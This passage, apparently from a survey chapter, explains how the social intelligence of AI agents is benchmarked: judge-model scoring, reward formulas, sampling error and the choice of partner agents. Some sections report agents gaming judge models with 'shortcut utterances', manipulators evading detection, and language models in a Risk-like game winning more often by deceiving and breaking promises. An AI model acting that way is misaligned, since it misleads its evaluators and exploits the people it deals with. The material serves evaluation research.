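A judge's faults matter more when developers use its scores for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) uses GPT-4's ratings to train agents. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), Wang, Chong and colleagues took this further by having a judge model estimate each agent's progress towards its goal after every remark. The small model they trained beat GPT-4o by 7.32% on goal completion. They concede that a judge may score nearly identical dialogues differently, and they ask whether agents trained this way acquire any social understanding or merely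 find "shortcut utterances" that raise the score. An agent might learn to announce that both sides have reached a deal, for instance, because the judge tends to give credit for such claims. To try to prevent this, they also reward remarks that carry out a planned strategy, but another judge model decides which remarks do.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent judge models on a different task. Three experts decided which of two models had replied better in each of 152 social situations, or whether both replies were good or both poor. Other human annotators matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched it only 43% to 45% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with a correlation of 0.71, because choosing between two good replies is harder than telling a successful negotiation from a failed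 one. They do suggest that judge models are safest to use where success is easy to observe, as when it depends on whether the chair was sold and at what price.

For that reason, Social Arena relies on human judgments for its main results. It defines social intelligence in language models as the ability to infer mental states and behave appropriately while staying in role. A model reads a scene and the conversation so far, writes down what the characters are thinking and feeling, and then writes the next reply. At least three annotators compare its output with another model's. The resulting 17,676 votes were used to rank 15 models.

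Each model replies only once and nobody in the scene answers, so the annotators vote on how a reply looks, and its consequences don't affect the score. Their written comments suggest that they wanted to know about those consequences too. The most frequent criticisms concerned behaviour more than insight into minds, and many were about whether a reply would calm a conflict or repair a relationship, which an annotator can only guess. Trained annotators are probably good at guessing this, and single replies take much less work to judge than whole conversations. But the benchmark still measures informed approval instead of the results that the relative definition would count.

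### Can the parts of social intelligence be separated?

Separate scores for goals, rules, secrets and relationships are only meaningful if these can vary independently. Norling (2016), in *Don't Lose Sight of the Forest*, doubts that researchers can study the parts of social intelligence in isolation. Programmers often build agents that model only trust, say, or only social norms. Norling argues that an agent's views of itself, of norms and of other minds all influence one another and its decisions. Trust, for example, depends on relationships, on noticing whether the other party is doing its share, and on what that party has committed to. Reputation depends on similar information. Leaving out one part may change how the others work, so researchers should know what effect an omission will have before they make it.

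Norling supports this with a sketch of how the parts connect, not with an experiment. The claim is about what happens inside a single agent, so the weak correlations found in the human studies don't count against it, because they compare people with each other. A driver needs both eyesight and reflexes to brake in time, even if the two are unrelated across the population. In Weis's studies, social understanding and social memory correlated at only 0.35 and 0.20, and in the medical students' role-plays, the average correlation between observed assertiveness, warmth and calmness was 0.18. People who are good at one of these are evidently often mediocre at another.

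A performance measure records what the whole agent achieves, so nobody has to divide its abilities into parts. However, a low score doesn't show why the agent did badly. An agent that sells a chair too cheaply may have misread the buyer, disliked confrontation or been bad at arithmetic.

### The successful manipulator

A more troubling objection is that a performance measure gives manipulators high scores. Thorndike counted the confidence man among people with social ability, and he also qualifies under the relative definition. If rewards are sums of money, the swindler who talks the most people out of their savings scores highest. Many people would hesitate to call this social intelligence, since the term usually implies some approval.

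One option is to accept that a skilled manipulator can score well on social intelligence. A skilled swindler understands victims, just as a skilled safe-breaker understands locks. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent advise pensioners would want to know if it can manipulate them, and a test that deducted marks for manipulation could hide this by giving an able manipulator the same score as an honest but inept agent. This answer is convincing as long as people read the score as a measure of ability. It fails when a company advertises its model as the most socially intelligent and customers take this as a recommendation.

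The choice of other agents also affects how well a manipulator does, as it did for the defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tester can make manipulation less successful by letting the manipulator's partners remember, retaliate and warn each other. But this works only if the partners detect the manipulation, so a manipulator who leaves everyone feeling well treated will do well in any population that can't detect it.

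SOTOPIA deals with the problem by deducting points. Suppose an agent lies to a friend and raises its goal score from 6 to 9, but its relationship score drops from 2 to −1 and its social rules score from 0 to −2. Its overall score falls by about 0.3. If neither the friend nor the judge notices the lie, only the goal score changes and the overall score rises by about 0.4. GPT-4's leniency on social rules is therefore a particular weakness, because the agents that most need to be caught are the best at avoiding notice.

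### Counting everyone's rewards

A tester who wants to exclude the manipulator altogether can count the rewards of all the agents involved. One could call the resulting property *cooperative intelligence*, the ability to bring about good results for everyone in an environment, oneself included. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use a similar term, cooperative social intelligence, more narrowly for the ability to perform as well as possible where the other agents share the same rewards. Whose rewards the tester counts matters a great deal when the agents' rewards differ, but makes no difference inside a team, where an agent can't gain at its partners' expense.

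The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this choice matters. The table below gives long-run averages per round, using the earlier population of 60% cooperators, 20% reciprocators and 20% defectors.

| Evaluated agent | Its own reward | Both players' rewards added together |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| Reciprocator | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cooperator | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Adding the partner's rewards to each agent's own exactly reverses the ranking. The defector's gains from cooperators cancel out in the total, because the cooperator loses 1 for every 1 the defector earns.

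In the new ranking, the cooperator beats the reciprocator only because of how the two treat defectors. Against a defector, the cooperator loses 1 every round and the defector gains 1, for a total of zero. The reciprocator defends itself, so both get −1/3, for a total of −2/3. Counting joint rewards therefore gives an agent credit for letting itself be exploited. Few people would call that intelligent, and outside the experiment it would probably encourage more exploitation.

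Joint rewards also don't measure skill in contests. In matching pennies, the players' rewards sum to zero however well either plays. In bargaining, joint rewards measure only part of an agent's skill. If a seller would accept as little as $60 for a chair and a buyer would pay up to $100, any sale between those prices produces a joint gain of $40. An agent that reliably closes such deals will score well, but one that also gets a good price for itself will score no higher.

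Tennenholtz and Madmon's *Artificial Social Intelligence* describes a framework for testing language models in economic games. It separately measures what each side gains, efficiency (whether trades happen exactly when the buyer values the goods more than the seller does), and fairness (how far the price is from the midpoint between their valuations). In the chair example, a sale at $99 would be efficient but unfair.

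Tennenholtz and Madmon would go further and shift the main focus of study from the single agent to whether populations of interacting agents produce good results. They cite research showing that several lenders can each pass a standard test of fairness towards different groups of borrowers while the market they form treats those groups unequally. If good conduct by individuals doesn't produce a good result for everyone, joint welfare is hard to credit to any one of them. A tester comparing individuals needs a score that can be attributed to each one, so an agent's own reward is the more natural choice.

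### Who decides what is rewarding?

Someone has to choose which rewards a test counts. In football the rules determine them, and a tester can safely assume that a hungry animal wants food. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 generated the situations and goals, and the researchers checked and corrected them. One situation requires two people to agree on what music to play. GPT-4 tended to suggest that each person pick a few songs, whereas people tended to hold out for what their instructions told them to want. Under a test that counts goals achieved, holding out is the better performance, though many parents would rate the compromise higher.

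The same objection applies to the alternatives. Whoever writes a trait questionnaire decides that warmth is part of social intelligence and thrift isn't, and whoever writes a knowledge test decides whose account of a feeling is correct. The advantage of explicit rewards is that a critic can change them and recalculate the scores, as in the table above for the prisoner's dilemma.

Human participants also have goals of their own. A participant who doesn't care whether an imaginary chair sells for $80 or $90 may give in out of boredom or good nature, and the tester will record this as a lack of skill. Paying participants according to their results helps, but some will still prefer to be nice.

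## Writing the definition as a formula and deriving a test from it

Once a tester has decided what earns rewards, every game the evaluated agent plays produces a number, and the tester needs a rule for combining these numbers into one score. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo build such a rule in four steps, their definitions 5 to 8. The rule can cover infinitely many games, so in definition 9 they reduce it to a test that somebody could run.

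### The formula

The basic quantity is the evaluated agent's average reward per step when it fills one slot of an environment and particular agents fill the others. Where chance plays a part, the formula uses the expected value. The average is taken over an endless game, so a defector's first-round gain against a reciprocator does not affect it, and an agent that needs a thousand rounds to work out its partner scores as well as one that needs two. The definition allows a tester who cares about the speed of learning to give later rewards less weight.

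Definition 5 keeps the line-up fixed and averages over environments, which is like following one group of friends through a series of games. Definition 6 keeps the environment fixed and averages over line-ups, as when a striker plays the same game with several different squads. Definition 7 does both but leaves the evaluated agent in the same slot throughout. Definition 8 also averages over slots:

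Υ(π) = Σ *w*ₘ(μ) · Σ *w*ₛ(*i*, μ) · Σ *w*ₗ(*l*) · *R*ᵢ(μ, *l*, π)

Here π is the evaluated agent and Υ (upsilon) is its social intelligence. The first sum runs over the environments μ, the second over the slots *i* of each environment, and the third over the line-ups *l* of agents that could fill the other slots. *R*ᵢ(μ, *l*, π) is the average reward that π gets in slot *i* with those agents.

The tester chooses each weight *w*. The environment weight *w*ₘ sets how much football counts compared with chess. The slot weight *w*ₛ sets how much playing in goal counts compared with playing in attack, so a club looking for a goalkeeper would put all the slot weight on playing in goal. The line-up weight *w*ₗ sets how much each possible group of partners and opponents counts.

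*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls any weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards across environments, with nonnegative weights, a "weighted intelligence measure", and gives Legg and Hutter's measure as the prototype. Definition 8 has the same form if we treat each combination of environment, slot and line-up as a single environment whose weight is the product of the three weights. Keeping the three weights separate is still useful because a critic who dislikes the choice of partners can change that weight without changing the others.

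Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, lists the worst case and the best case as alternatives to a weighted average for combining results. In the earlier population of cooperators, reciprocators and defectors, a defector and a reciprocator both get −1/3 with their worst partner, so a worst-case score would rank them equally. Someone choosing an agent to deal with strangers might prefer that score, because Definition 8 lets a very good result with common partners make up for a very bad one with rare partners.

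### Keeping agents and environments apart

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo assume that a line-up has the same weight in every environment it fits. The weight could in principle depend on the environment, since a tester might want experienced players for chess and beginners for football. They make this assumption because they want partners that can take part in many different environments, and because they want to be able to change the population without rewriting the environments.

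Two further assumptions reduce the line-up weights to a weight for each agent. An agent has the same weight whichever slot it fills, and the weight of a line-up is the product of the weights of its members. If copiers make up 20% of the population, a line-up of two copiers has a weight of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The agents' weights need to add up to 1. If they added up to 2, the line-ups for a game with nine other players would have a total weight of 2⁹, or 512, compared with 2 for a two-player game, and large games would dominate the score just because they have more players.

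These assumptions make the formula much easier to use, but they exclude some realistic situations. Two bridge players who have practised together for years would mostly appear in separate line-ups, because the product treats every seat as an independent draw. A population of chess programs couldn't fill the slots in a football match. The formula also draws team-mates and opponents from the same population, although Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo mention that a tester could use a separate one for each. Definition 8 doesn't require these assumptions, so a tester who wants practised pairs can weight whole line-ups instead.

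### A worked example with two environments

Suppose a test gives equal weight to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and repeated matching pennies. In matching pennies, the player in slot 1 gets 1 and the player in slot 2 gets −1 if their coins match, and the rewards are reversed if the coins differ. Each player sees what the other showed in the previous round.

The population has to play both games, so the example describes its members by the order in which each game's actions are listed. The first action is cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and heads in the other game, and the second is defect and tails, respectively. In this population, 60% of agents always take the first action, 20% always take the second, and 20% are copiers, which start with the first action and then repeat the other player's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are cooperators, defectors and reciprocators. The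 tester chooses the order of the actions, and if defection were listed first, the same description would produce a population with 60% defectors.

Suppose the evaluated agent always shows tails. In slot 1 it wins by matching, so it loses to the 60% who show heads and beats the 20% who show tails. It also beats the copiers, which soon show tails too. Its average is −0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.2. In slot 2 every result is reversed, so it averages 0.2. A copier averages 1 in slot 1, where it ends up matching everybody, and −1 in slot 2.

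| Evaluated agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies, slot 1 | Matching pennies, slot 2 | Score with equal slot weights | Score with all weight on slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first action | 0.07 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Copier | 0.20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Always second action | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With equal slot weights, the agent that always takes the second action scores highest, at 0.23, while the copier scores 0.10. If all the weight is on slot 1, the copier scores highest, at 0.60, and the agent that always takes the second action comes last, at 0.13. The environments, the population and the agents' behaviour are the same in both cases. The copier scores higher than the other agent once slot 1 has more than about 61% of the slot weight.

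Equal slot weights cancel out the matching pennies scores here, even though they look like the neutral choice. None of the three agents changes its play according to its slot, so what each one gains in slot 1 it loses in slot 2. Half the test's weight is therefore on a game that contributes nothing to the comparison. A more capable agent could gain from that game by noticing from its rewards whether it needed to match or to differ, and then copying the other player or doing the opposite. Against a copier in slot 2, it could alternate between heads and tails, since the copier would always be one move behind. Such an agent would average 1 in both slots. If it also worked out which partners to exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, it would average 0.60 there, for a total score of 0.80 whatever the slot weights.

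### Symmetry

Slot weights make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because the game is symmetric, so each agent gets the same result if the agents swap slots. In any symmetric environment, a tester can always put the evaluated agent in slot 1 and get the same score with less work. Matching pennies is not symmetric. When two identical agents always show tails, the one in slot 1 wins every round.

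Teams complicate the idea. If slots 1 and 2 form one team and slots 3 and 4 another, swapping the agents in slots 2 and 3 breaks up both partnerships, so we shouldn't expect the results to stay the same. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore consider only swaps that keep team-mates together, and they require teams of equal size. They also distinguish swaps within a team from swaps between teams. Five-a-side football is symmetric between teams if both halves of the pitch are alike, but not within a team, because a striker and a goalkeeper will get different results if they change places.

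A tester can also remove the slot weights by always using slot 1 and adding a second version of matching pennies with the roles reversed. This shortens the formula, but the tester must still decide how much each version counts, so environment weights replace the slot weights.

### Rewards on a common scale

Averages of this kind need bounded rewards, because a sum over infinitely many environments might otherwise grow without limit. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo keep every reward between −1 and 1. It is convenient to make each set of weights add up to 1, so that the final score also lies between −1 and 1.

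A common scale also prevents one environment from dominating the average. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one problem scored from 0 to 1 and another scored from 0 to 10,000. Averaging the raw scores gives the second problem nearly all the influence, whatever its assigned weight. Using raw scores can be right if both are in the same unit, such as euros, but usually the tester has to rescale them.

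Rescaling doesn't give the environments equal influence, though. Both games in the worked example have rewards between −1 and 1, but the three agents' averages span 0.40 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.20 in slot 1 of matching pennies. With all the weight on slot 1, matching pennies separates the agents three times as widely as the prisoner's dilemma does, so it decides the ranking. A reader can't see this from equal environment weights, and the tester has to look at how far the scores spread in each environment.

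### Teams, competition and cooperation

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguish competitive social intelligence, the ability to do well where others compete for the same rewards, from cooperative social intelligence, the ability to do well where others share the rewards. The formula has no separate term for either. The difference comes from how the environment arranges its slots into teams.

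If all the slots form one team, everybody gets the same reward and the environment measures only cooperation. If there are two teams of one slot each and their rewards always add up to zero, as in matching pennies, it measures only competition, while football involves both. With larger teams, the teams' total rewards must still add up to zero, so if two team-mates get 1/4 each, their three opponents get −1/6 each. A single overall score combines cooperation and competition, so a tester who wants to measure them separately should report a score for each kind of environment.

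Two unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma receive the same reward at every step, so their slots could count as a team under the 2014 definition of a team, even though the rewards match only because of how the two play. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, rule this out by requiring equal rewards whatever agents are present.

Fixed teams guarantee that an agent has someone to cooperate with. The two researchers introduced them because they thought agents with little social intelligence were unlikely to form alliances on their own. The drawback is that an agent in a fixed team never has to choose its partners, win them over, or decide when to leave them.

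Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied how hard this can be. In one of their games, three players each choose between two actions and share a prize of 1. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. If only two match, those two get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. Suppose one player always repeats the same action. The remaining two would do best to switch to the other action together, but whoever switches alone gets nothing. Simple learning programs almost always learned to copy the player who never switched, so each got 1/3. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, and they found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games.

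Language models can benefit from alliances they arrange themselves. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had them play a four-player war game based on *Risk*, in which each player tries to conquer two secretly assigned regions. There are no teams and only one player can win, but players can negotiate in private, send each other troops and break their promises. The researchers suggested forming alliances but let the models choose their partners. Agents drawn from a pool of six models won 22.2% of their games, but only 12.3% when they were prevented from negotiating. Agents told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7%, although that drop could be due to chance. Breaking alliances also helped, as agents told to deceive when necessary kept fewer of their agreements and won 32.7% of their games.

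Definition 8 can include this game unchanged. The game has four slots, each its own team, and a well-chosen alliance raises the evaluated agent's reward like any other good move. Fixed-team tests therefore leave out the choice of allies because of the environments the tester picks, not because of the formula. The original reason for relying on fixed teams is weaker when agents can choose their own allies, as these models did. A test made up only of fixed-team games would miss a skill that nearly doubled the win rate here.

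The formula doesn't record who allied with whom. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models this as a game in which each agent has preferences over possible coalitions. The model assumes that these preferences depend only on who is in the agent's own coalition. That is reasonable for groups of models working on separate tasks, but not for the war game, where the value of a pact with one neighbour depends on whether the other two players have also made one.

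### From the formula to a finite test

Even a modest version of definition 8 involves many games. With three kinds of agent to fill the nine other slots, five-a-side football has 3⁹, or 19,683, line-ups for each position, and nearly 197,000 for all ten. With more kinds of agent or endless games, nobody could calculate the score by playing every game.

Definition 9 therefore samples *episodes*. An episode is one environment, one slot for the evaluated agent and one line-up of other agents, played for a limited number of steps. The tester chooses how many episodes to run, how long each lasts, and the probabilities for drawing environments, slots and line-ups. The test result is the average reward over the sampled episodes, with each weighted by the product of its three weights from definition 8.

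Each partner has both a weight and a sampling probability, and the two are easy to confuse. The weight is how much the partner matters to the thing being measured, so changing it changes the definition of social intelligence. The sampling probability determines how often the partner turns up in the test, and changing it should affect only how quickly the test approaches the right answer.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo warn against mixing them up, but they also say that the two may be equal, so that the test converges quickly. Combined with the weights already in definition 9, this creates a trap. Suppose a tester measures a defector in the prisoner's dilemma against the usual 60% cooperators, 20% reciprocators and 20% defectors. The tester draws partners in those proportions, possibly drawing the same kind many times, and then weights each result by 0.6, 0.2 or 0.2 as the formula says.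 Each share now counts twice. Cooperators get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the other two kinds get 0.04 each. After dividing by the total of 0.44, cooperators have 82% of the influence instead of 60%, and with enough episodes the test gives the defector

(0.36 × 1 − 0.08 × 1/3) / 0.44 = 0.76.

The true value is 0.47, and running more episodes only brings the result closer to 0.76.

Counting the weights twice squares them, which can also change a ranking. Suppose one agent leads another by some amount with a partner whose weight is 0.4, and trails by the same amount with each of three other partners whose weights are 0.2. It should rank second, because 0.4 is less than the three partners' total weight of 0.6. With squared weights it ranks first, because 0.16 is more than 0.12.

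The tester can avoid this mistake by matching the average to how partners are drawn. If partners are drawn in proportion to their weights, a plain average is correct. In their approximation of universal intelligence, Legg and Veness generated environments from random bits, which already makes longer programs rarer in the right proportion, so they dropped the weight from the calculation. If the tester draws every kind of partner equally often, the average should include the weights. For any other sampling scheme, the tester can multiply each result by the partner's weight divided by its probability of being drawn, and then take a plain average.

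When everything is deterministic, repeating an episode gives the same result, so the definition calls for sampling without repeats. The defector then needs only three episodes, one with each kind of partner. Weighting the three results by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives exactly 0.47 if the games are long enough.

### Choosing which episodes to run

Sampling partners in proportion to their weight is correct but often not the best choice. A partner with 1% of the weight has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a hundred episodes. If the evaluated agent behaves unusually with that partner, the tester may want to draw that partner ten times as often and count each of those episodes a tenth as much.

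If the tester instead runs only the episodes with the greatest weight, Hernández-Orallo points out, developers could predict which exercises would be in the test and build systems that specialise in them. He recommends varying the exercises. In one of his examples, the tester sorts exercises by similarity into five groups of 20 to 110, runs ten from each group, and multiplies each group's results by its size. Similar exercises give much the same information, so ten can represent a large group. Definition 9 allows such schemes because it assigns probabilities to whole samples instead of single episodes, so a tester can rule out samples that are too uniform.

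Legg and Veness used a similar method. They divided environments into groups and sampled most heavily from groups with more varied results and greater weight. They report that this made their test roughly four times as efficient. They also tested competing agents on the same sample of environments, so that no agent could score higher by drawing easier ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a defector and a reciprocator each meet their own randomly drawn partners, the difference between their rewards has a variance of 0.50 per episode. With the second method, they meet the same partners and the variance is 0.28, so the tester needs about 43% fewer episodes for an equally precise comparison. The variance is lower because both agents do well with cooperators and badly with defectors, so a lucky draw raises both rewards.

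### Error, reliability and efficiency

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a test's error as the average squared difference between its result and the true value over many repetitions of the test. This error is the sum of the squared *bias*, where bias is how far the test is off on average, and the *variance*, which measures how much the result varies between repetitions. Running more episodes reduces the variance but not the bias, which comes from how the tester samples or how long the episodes are and has to be corrected by changing those.

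For the defector, a single long episode gives 1 with probability 0.6 and −1/3 with probability 0.4, so the variance is (4/3)² × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.427. If the tester draws partners in proportion to their weights and takes a plain average, the average is unbiased and its mean squared error is 0.427 divided by the number of episodes.

| Episodes | Test error | Typical size of the error (its square root) | Reliability | Reliability per episode |
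|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.065 | 0.996 | 0.010 |

Ten episodes are too few for most purposes. The defector's true lead over the reciprocator is 0.27, not much more than the typical error of 0.21. About 1 in 18 ten-episode tests would score the defector below 0.20, the reciprocator's true score. With a hundred episodes, this would almost never happen.

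Short episodes add some bias, because the defector's first-round gain against a reciprocator counts for more. The defector's expected score would be 0.49 instead of 0.47 with ten-round episodes, and 0.60 with two-round episodes.

The double weighting described above is worse, because its bias of 0.29 adds 0.085 to the error however many episodes the tester runs. That is twice the total error of ten properly averaged episodes. The bias would also be hard to notice. The true value is usually unknown, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest estimating it from a very large sample and comparing the ordinary test's result with that estimate. If the large sample uses the same faulty weighting, both results will be near 0.76 and the test will wrongly appear accurate.

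The reliability column uses the formula they offer as an example, *e* to the power of minus the test error, which equals 1 for a perfect test. Any decreasing function of the error would do, and this one makes a test look rather better than it is. A test that can easily misplace an agent by 0.21 still has a reliability of 0.96, which sounds high, so the typical error is the more useful figure to publish.

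They define efficiency as reliability divided by the time the test takes. The last column of the table shows that if every episode takes equally long, a single episode is the most efficient test, although its result is almost worthless. The same problem arises with agents other than the defector. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the variance of one episode can't exceed 1, so with plain averaging, efficiency always falls as the test gets longer. A tester can still use efficiency to compare two tests of the same length. To choose a length, a tester should decide how much error is acceptable and then look for the quickest test that stays within that limit.

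The time a test needs also depends on what happens within each episode. In matching pennies every move immediately affects the rewards, so a few dozen rounds are often enough, although a short test will miss an agent that changes its behaviour in round 10,000. In other environments most steps reveal little about the agent, because actions rarely affect rewards or because an early mistake leaves the agent stuck. Steps also reveal little when the opponent is far too strong or far too weak, since nearly every evaluated agent will get the same result.

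Psychologists often save time with adaptive tests, which give harder questions to people who answer the first ones correctly. Definition 9 doesn't include this, because each episode is independent of earlier results. An adaptive social test would have to use harder partners instead of harder questions, and the tester would need to know beforehand how hard it is to do well with each partner.

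## Choosing the other agents

The formula works with any population, so a tester has to choose one on other grounds. The candidates range from every program a computer could run to a few dozen people recruited online.

### All computable agents

To avoid favouring particular agents, a tester can include every computable agent and give shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. But very simple agents then get most of the weight, the same problem as before. The evaluated agent can learn to predict them, but it can't persuade them or earn their trust.

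Alexander argues in *Extended subdomains* that this problem affects any benchmark whose test cases are simple or come from a simple random procedure. The other characters in an Atari game, for example, follow short scripts. A tester could replace a script with a random program, but the chance of getting an intelligent one would be negligible. The argument depends on intelligent programs making up a tiny share of all programs of a given length. This is plausible unless the programming language was designed around an intelligent agent, such as one in which a single character stands for the complete agent.

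A few simple partners are still useful in a test, because they show whether an agent wastes effort by repeatedly punishing a partner that can't react.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández Orallo and colleagues proposed to start with these simple agents and let selection improve them. They named the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution, because intelligence on Earth evolved among other living things. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

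1. Draw an environment μ with probability 2^−*K*(μ), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it.
2. Draw an agent π for each slot in the same way, with probability 2^−*K*(π). These agents are generation 0.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the environment and all its agents to get the probability of the whole situation.
4. Let the agents interact for several steps.
5. With some fixed probability, replace the environment with a new one drawn as in step 1.
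6. Remove each agent with a probability that depends on its past rewards, and fill its place with an agent drawn from the previous generation's distribution.
7. Treat the resulting mixture of agents as the next generation, and return to step 3.

Selection can change the mix of agents in the prisoner's dilemma population. Suppose a very large population starts with 60% cooperators, 20% reciprocators and 20% defectors, and an agent's chance of removal falls steadily from 1 at an average reward of −1 to 0 at an average reward of 1. Defectors do best at first and make up about 55% of the population by generation 14. By then they have few cooperators left to exploit, so they gradually die out, leaving about 95% reciprocators and 5% cooperators.

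This population becomes harder to exploit without anyone having to judge how intelligent its members are. But the tester still has to choose a generation. A defector would outscore a reciprocator in a test using any generation from 0 to 9, and a reciprocator would outscore it from generation 10 onwards.

Nobody can carry out the full procedure, which covers all programs instead of three. No general method can find the length of the shortest program, or tell whether a randomly drawn program will ever choose an action. Capable agents are also so rare in generation 0 that finding them by selection would require searching through an enormous number of useless ones. Hernández Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is uncomputable in many ways and leaves many options open. As a practical alternative, they suggest certifying agents at one level of intelligence and using them to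 build the test for the next.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later concluded that it isn't easy to get either a definition or a test procedure from this scheme. Alexander objects that a method for generating intelligent partners would be almost as hard to build as general artificial intelligence. That objection is weaker now that a tester can download a capable language model, but someone still has to decide which models to include.

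### Six programs in nine cells

In the 2012 experiments, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues studied how simple agents affect one another's scores. They tested six programs in 100 environments of nine connected cells each, with the figures Good and Evil leaving positive and negative rewards as before. An "oracle" had access to Good's next move. A simple follower stepped towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and another program moved at random. The other three were the standard learning programs Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning.

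| Programs in the cells | Steps | Average reward of the learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 10,000 | Close to the follower's score of about 0.5 |
| All six, competing | 10,000 | About the same as the random mover, near 0 |
| Three learners and the random mover, competing | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners, competing | 100,000 | About 0.2 for two of them and 0.1 for QV-learning |

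The oracle does not seem to have caused the learners' poor results by taking the rewards. The follower, a simple program, picked up almost everything that the oracle lost in the same crowd. The learners also did badly without the oracle and the follower, which fits the researchers' explanation that extra agents multiply the situations a learner has to tell apart.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with each added program. Good and Evil can't share a cell, so they and one program can occupy nine cells in at most 9 × 8 × 9 = 648 ways. With six programs there are about 38 million ways, and a learner that treats each one separately can see only a tiny fraction of them in 10,000 steps. With three programs there are about 52,000, which is more manageable in 100,000 steps.

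Pooling rewards didn't reliably help. When the three learners and the random mover pooled their rewards, the learners did even worse than when they competed, probably because each one's reward depended on moves it hadn't made. Without the random mover, pooling helped slightly. A team of two Q-learning programs also competed against a team of two SARSA programs. The teams did about equally well, but within each team one program typically averaged around 0.13 and the other stayed close to 0.

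An agent whose score falls among other agents therefore doesn't necessarily lack social skill. These learners would probably have done as badly among mindless moving objects. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that one generation of the Darwin-Wallace procedure might be enough to make a test much harder, and that testers could use partners less intelligent than the evaluated agent. But their results don't show that the added difficulty is social.

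### Partners made from the evaluated agent

A tester can also get capable partners by reusing the agent under test. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) considered environments that simulate the evaluated agent and base their rewards on what it would do in hypothetical situations. For example, an environment might reward the agent only if it would have refused a bribe that nobody offered. They argue that an agent must reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average in such environments, so they propose average performance across them as a measure of self-reflection.

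Alexander applies the idea to social intelligence. Perhaps few of these environments are social, and he says he doesn't know how to select the ones that are. But some clearly are, such as a game in which the agent plays with a copy of itself. He proves that a tester can convert any test that takes a partner's program as input into one of about the same length in which the partner is always a copy of the evaluated agent. For example, "Play *Super Breakout* with a copy of yourself" takes little more code than the game alone, however intelligent the agent is. The method requires the agent's program, so it won't work for people.

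Alexander also thinks that when agents are of very different kinds, it is fairer to test each one with copies of itself. It would be arbitrary to judge a Martian by how well it raises a human baby, but reasonable to judge humans and Martians by how well each raises a baby of its own kind.

Alexander argues that playing with a copy can still be social because copies can have different experiences. In his example, an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against a copy that learns from every round twice, so the two should come to play differently. The environment takes 10 or 20 lines of code. A more ambitious one could contain a community of copies, each trained differently.

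Copies of the evaluated agent are a poor basis for comparing agents, because each agent meets a different population. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays an exact copy of itself and takes each slot equally often will always average zero, so a beginner and a world champion would get the same score. Training the copy differently can break the tie, but the beginner would still have a much easier opponent. In cooperative games, copies can also succeed through habits that no other partner would understand.

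### Programs that cooperate only with themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed how serious this last problem can be. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, and serve it in a dish. Each serving earns both players 20 points. They trained some programs by having them play with copies of themselves (*self-play*) and others within a population of similar programs. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the games into two groups, and used one group to build a model of human play. They then trained another program with that model.

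The self-play programs did very well with each other. When paired with a second human model, based on the other group of games, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. The program trained with a human model did much better.

The researchers then tested the programs with 60 people. The program trained with a human model outscored both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play and *p* < 0.01 against population training), though smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other programs' habits, which the human model couldn't do. If so, the simulations correctly identified the best program but underestimated how well the others would work with people.

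Those habits were often inconvenient. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs usually played as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited for their partner to deliver soup from it, even while the partner was filling the other.

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why self-play had nevertheless produced champions at Go, where an opponent's mistakes help the program. In the competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner but gets only 1 when the partner makes a mistake, because an unexpected move can ruin a joint plan.

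### Trained partners kept back for the test

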